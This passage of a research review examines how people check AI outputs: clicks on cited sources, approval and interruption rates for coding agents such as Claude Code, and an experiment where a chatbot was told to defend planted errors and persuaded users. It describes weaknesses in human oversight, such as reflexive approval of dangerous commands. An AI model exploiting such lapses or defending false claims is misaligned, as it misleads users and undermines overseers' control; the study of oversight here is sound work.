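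Huiberts had good reason to trust the Hirsch result without knowing why it is true. Software can catch errors that human reviewers miss. Quanta Magazine reports that the startup Axiom Math, while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The magazine also reports that a paper from Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks but was full of errors. Lean rejects invalid steps, so errors in formalized work are most likely to be in the statements, definitions or assumptions.

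In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by discussing it and using it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Huiberts's reaction suggests that a software check can now replace some of that process. But discussing a proof also teaches people why the result holds, which they don't learn from Lean accepting it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that uses a more natural code. Such a proof wouldn't make the result more certain, but it might be much easier to learn from.

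For software, trust without understanding is often enough. Someone who opens a file doesn't need to know why the program won't crash, but a developer who has to change the program needs to know how it works. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) argues that AI coding agents leave people with gaps in their understanding of programs, so people need other ways to be sure the programs are correct. Formal verification can provide that assurance without closing those gaps.

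These cases provide little evidence about ordinary users, because Huiberts, Kalai and Moshkovitz are specialists who knew the problems well and could tell what a Lean proof covers. Someone without that background may see only the words "formally verified", and Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use this phrase to mean many different things. In Li and Aral's study, invalid links raised trust about as much as valid ones, so the label might also reassure people about things the proof doesn't cover.

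The cases are also mostly successes that companies chose to announce. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 major open problems to get its 372 results. Nobody gave the specialists a mixture of sound and faulty results, so the cases can't show how well specialists tell the two apart. An experiment could give ordinary users programs with valid proofs, where half the programs lack something the user needs, and count how many people notice.

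## Records of use, surveys and interviews

In most experiments so far, researchers asked people to judge an answer, which gave them a reason to look at the evidence beside it. Logs from browsers and coding tools record what people do in everyday use, when nobody asks them to judge. Surveys and interviews collect people's own accounts of what they do.

### How often people open sources

People rarely open the sources that Google cites in its AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app record it in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked one of its sources in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

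The 1% could be slightly too low because the count covers at most three links per summary, or slightly too high because it includes clicks on ordinary results that the summary also cited. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some users may have seen a different page.

People shown the other 99% of summaries may have ignored them, or checked them by clicking an ordinary result or visiting a site they already knew, so the figure doesn't show that they believed the summaries without checking.

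Summaries may not be the reason people clicked less, because Google shows them mostly for questions and long searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the wording of each search and for each person's habits. They estimate that the odds of clicking a result after a two-word search were roughly half as high when a summary appeared. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the odds were only about a fifth lower, though this estimate is less certain. The researchers warn that browsing data can't establish the cause.

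People also seldom go from a chatbot to an outside website. In records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of 61.7 million Google searches (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*). About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside site in those ten months.

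In many of these sessions, ChatGPT didn't search the web, so the rate for answers with sources is probably higher. But a session can contain several answers, which would make the rate per answer lower. Shi and colleagues note that a session without a recorded visit could mean that the user was satisfied, that they gave up, or that the browser didn't record where a visit came from. People also follow links to buy something or use a tool, so a visit doesn't necessarily mean that they were checking the answer.

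Visits were most common when the household was also browsing sites for developers (13.6% of sessions) or academic research (12.9%). People may check more in these fields, or they may need the documents for other reasons.

In the experiment with the invented chatbot Theta, people opened a link 26% of the time when they could. The field records use units too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that experiments overestimate how often people open sources.

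### How long programmers spend checking

Programmers using Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions, according to research by Mozannar and colleagues cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). At the time of that research, Copilot mainly suggested code as people typed.

That figure may not apply to current coding agents, which can change many files before anyone reviews the changes. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of such agents in August and September 2026, but asked how demanding the checking was rather than how long it took. Of these users, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Yet 83% said agents reduced their workload.

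Asking people to estimate the time would not be enough, because they can misjudge it. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

### What users of coding agents approve and reject

Coding agents often show a command or a plan and wait for approval, so their logs record many more decisions about intermediate evidence than browsing data does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes use of the company's agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives further figures. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the table, a turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

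| What users did | Counted out of | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act without any approval | Sessions | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions | Anthropic, February |
| Interrupted the agent | Turns | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic, February |
| Interrupted the agent | Turns | 4.5% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Objected after the agent had finished | Turns | 45.7% | Baumann and colleagues |
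| Approved a request to run an action | Requests | 97% | Anthropic, August |
| Rejected a plan | Plans | 39% | Anthropic, August |

The company interprets the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. It published the figure when it replaced these requests with an automated check for many users, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The rate is consistent with careful review as well. If 3% of commands are harmful, a user who rejects exactly those will approve 97%, as will a user who rejects 3% at random.

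An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence of reflexive approval. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests, though testers who approve quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. If they refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users refuse requests (3%), they refused the dangerous command only about 11 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

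Claude Code users rejected plans 13 times as often as single actions. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and rejecting it early can save a lot of work. In the plan-then-execute experiment, people trusted faulty plans about as often as correct ones, but those plans were for tasks the researchers had invented. Claude Code users know their own goals, which should make a misunderstanding easier to spot. They may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, and the logs don't show how many of the rejected plans were faulty.

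Experienced users gave fewer approvals but interrupted more, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they still monitor the agent. Part of the increase may occur because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer reject an action when the agent proposes it, so they have to interrupt instead. Users also made many interruptions for reasons other than finding a mistake. They stepped in to give corrections or missing technical details in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

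In the logs from Baumann and colleagues, users often objected, whether by correcting the agent, rejecting what it did or reporting that something had failed. This suggests that users pay more attention to results than to single steps. The agents took nearly nine actions for every message, so inspecting each action would have been tedious. A language model labeled the objections, and the users were developers and early adopters, who may supervise their agents more closely than most people do.

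Users objected about as often when the agent had written almost all the code as when they had written it themselves, but a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code, compared with 0.12 in the human-written code. Users may notice when a program fails to run but not when it is insecure. Differences between the projects could also explain the gap.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) reports that, in 11,579 coding sessions, some developers left part of the work of understanding and validating code to the agent.

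### Behavior that goes with accepting planted errors

Records like these would be more useful if researchers knew which behaviors go with missing an AI's mistakes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviors in 77 people recruited from two universities, in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. The study was an experiment with realistic tasks and planted errors, not a record of ordinary use.

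Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarizing a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers gave the chatbot a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 false facts about the trip, and told it to defend them if challenged. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Software grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long. The researchers compared these groups with how much each person's final work reflected the errors.

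| Task | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and trip | Read the task closely at the start | No matching pattern |
| Trip | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Summary | Edited particular words and phrases | Scrolled quickly and moved long blocks of text |
| Ranking | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items alone | Returned to the chatbot for each choice |
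| Ranking | No matching pattern | Paused, then questioned the chatbot and accepted its answer |

The last pattern is the most worrying because these participants had doubts and acted on them. They asked the chatbot sensible questions, such as why salt tablets were useful, or objected that there is no air on the moon. But they were questioning the same chatbot that had made the error, and one reported that "it convinced me". Anyone who counted follow-up questions in a log as checking would have classed these participants as careful. The pattern came from only nine participants, though.

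The overreliance scores also have problems. For the ranking task, the score was a person's error points with the chatbot minus their error points without it. Suppose two people copy the same bad ranking from the chatbot and get 60 error points. If one had 30 points alone and the other had 50, their overreliance scores are 30 and 10, although they relied on the chatbot equally. For the other tasks, the score was the share of planted errors that remained in what the person wrote, so a person could lower it by writing less.

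The researchers also didn't measure how much correct material people discarded, so the careful behavior may include some needless rejection. Copying a correct paragraph saves time. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict overreliance from behavior, and that time pressure could have produced some of the same patterns.

### What people say about checking

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code might not reveal that the agent had deleted or exposed something while working.

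Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because developers who approve actions freely run into more problems and learn about the risks that way.

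Developers who said they inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. These developers may be more careful in general, or a list of changes may give them something definite to check.

Confidence in AI may also affect how much people check its answers. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. This could be overreliance, or calibrated trust if those workers used AI for tasks it did well. The survey results can't show which it is without data on how often the AI was right.

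Students in one small survey said they value being able to check an AI's work. Chakraborty, Mittermaier and Michael (2026), in *The Case for Vibe Modeling*, asked students about four imagined software projects in which an AI system produced diagrams as well as code, and received 17 responses. When the AI wrote code and then drew a diagram of it, the most common reasons for trust were that people could oversee or correct the work (10 students), the AI showed its reasoning or intermediate steps (9), and they could verify the results independently (7). The most common reasons for distrust were that the AI didn't know the specific context (11) and might oversimplify (9). Eight students worried that an explanation could sound convincing and be wrong.

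The researchers suggest that trust tends to be higher when the diagram comes before the code. Their counts only weakly support this. Only five students cited visible reasoning or steps in each of the two projects where the diagram came first, though fewer students may have answered those questions. More importantly, nobody used such a system, so the study doesn't show whether the students would read the diagrams or notice a mistake in one.

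Chen and colleagues interviewed people about reading long reasoning traces and found that they looked for different things. One began with the plan, another began with key assumptions and results, and a third first looked for repetition, which they took as a sign that the model was struggling. Several complained that the traces were too long. Some checked steps in a web browser or against what they already knew. Such checks are more promising than asking the same model again.

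People say they want to be able to verify an answer, but they seldom open its sources. They may still value having a link for the rare occasion when they need it. The danger is that a link reassures them even when they don't open it, as some of the Theta participants reported. The experiments on finding planted errors also showed that people's stated preferences are a poor guide to which display works best.

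### When not checking makes sense

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe reliance as depending on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. They also note that people have limited time and attention. Suppose that opening a source to check an answer takes one minute, 5% of answers are wrong, and a wrong answer wastes ten minutes. Even a perfect check would save only half a minute per answer on average, which is less than the minute it takes. If a wrong answer would waste 1,000 minutes, the same check would save 50 minutes on average.

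Mistakes also do less harm when people can undo them. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for developers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though Claude made these classifications with a limited view of the systems involved. For the other actions, it may be reasonable to wait for the result and fix what is wrong. But at a rate of 0.8%, someone who approved 1,000 actions without looking would let through about eight irreversible ones. Checking few actions is therefore sensible only if people still check the ones that matter most.

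### What records leave out

Most logs don't record which answers were right, so they can't show whether users' trust is calibrated. Ibrahim and colleagues classified 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that the number involving overreliance rose as AI spread. That count can't show whether users became less careful, because nobody knows how often people relied on AI without an incident.

Researchers could fill the gap by having experts judge random samples of the commands users approved and rejected. Suppose that users approve 9,700 of 10,000 commands, and the experts estimate from the samples that 1% of the approved commands and half of the rejected ones were harmful. By those estimates, users approved 97 of 247 harmful commands (39%) and 9,603 of 9,753 harmless ones (98%), so discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is about 59 percentage points. If 3% of the approved commands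 and 3% of the rejected ones were harmful, the overall approval rate would be the same but discrimination would be zero. The experts would also have to ask users what they had wanted, since a command can be harmless and still not do what the user meant.
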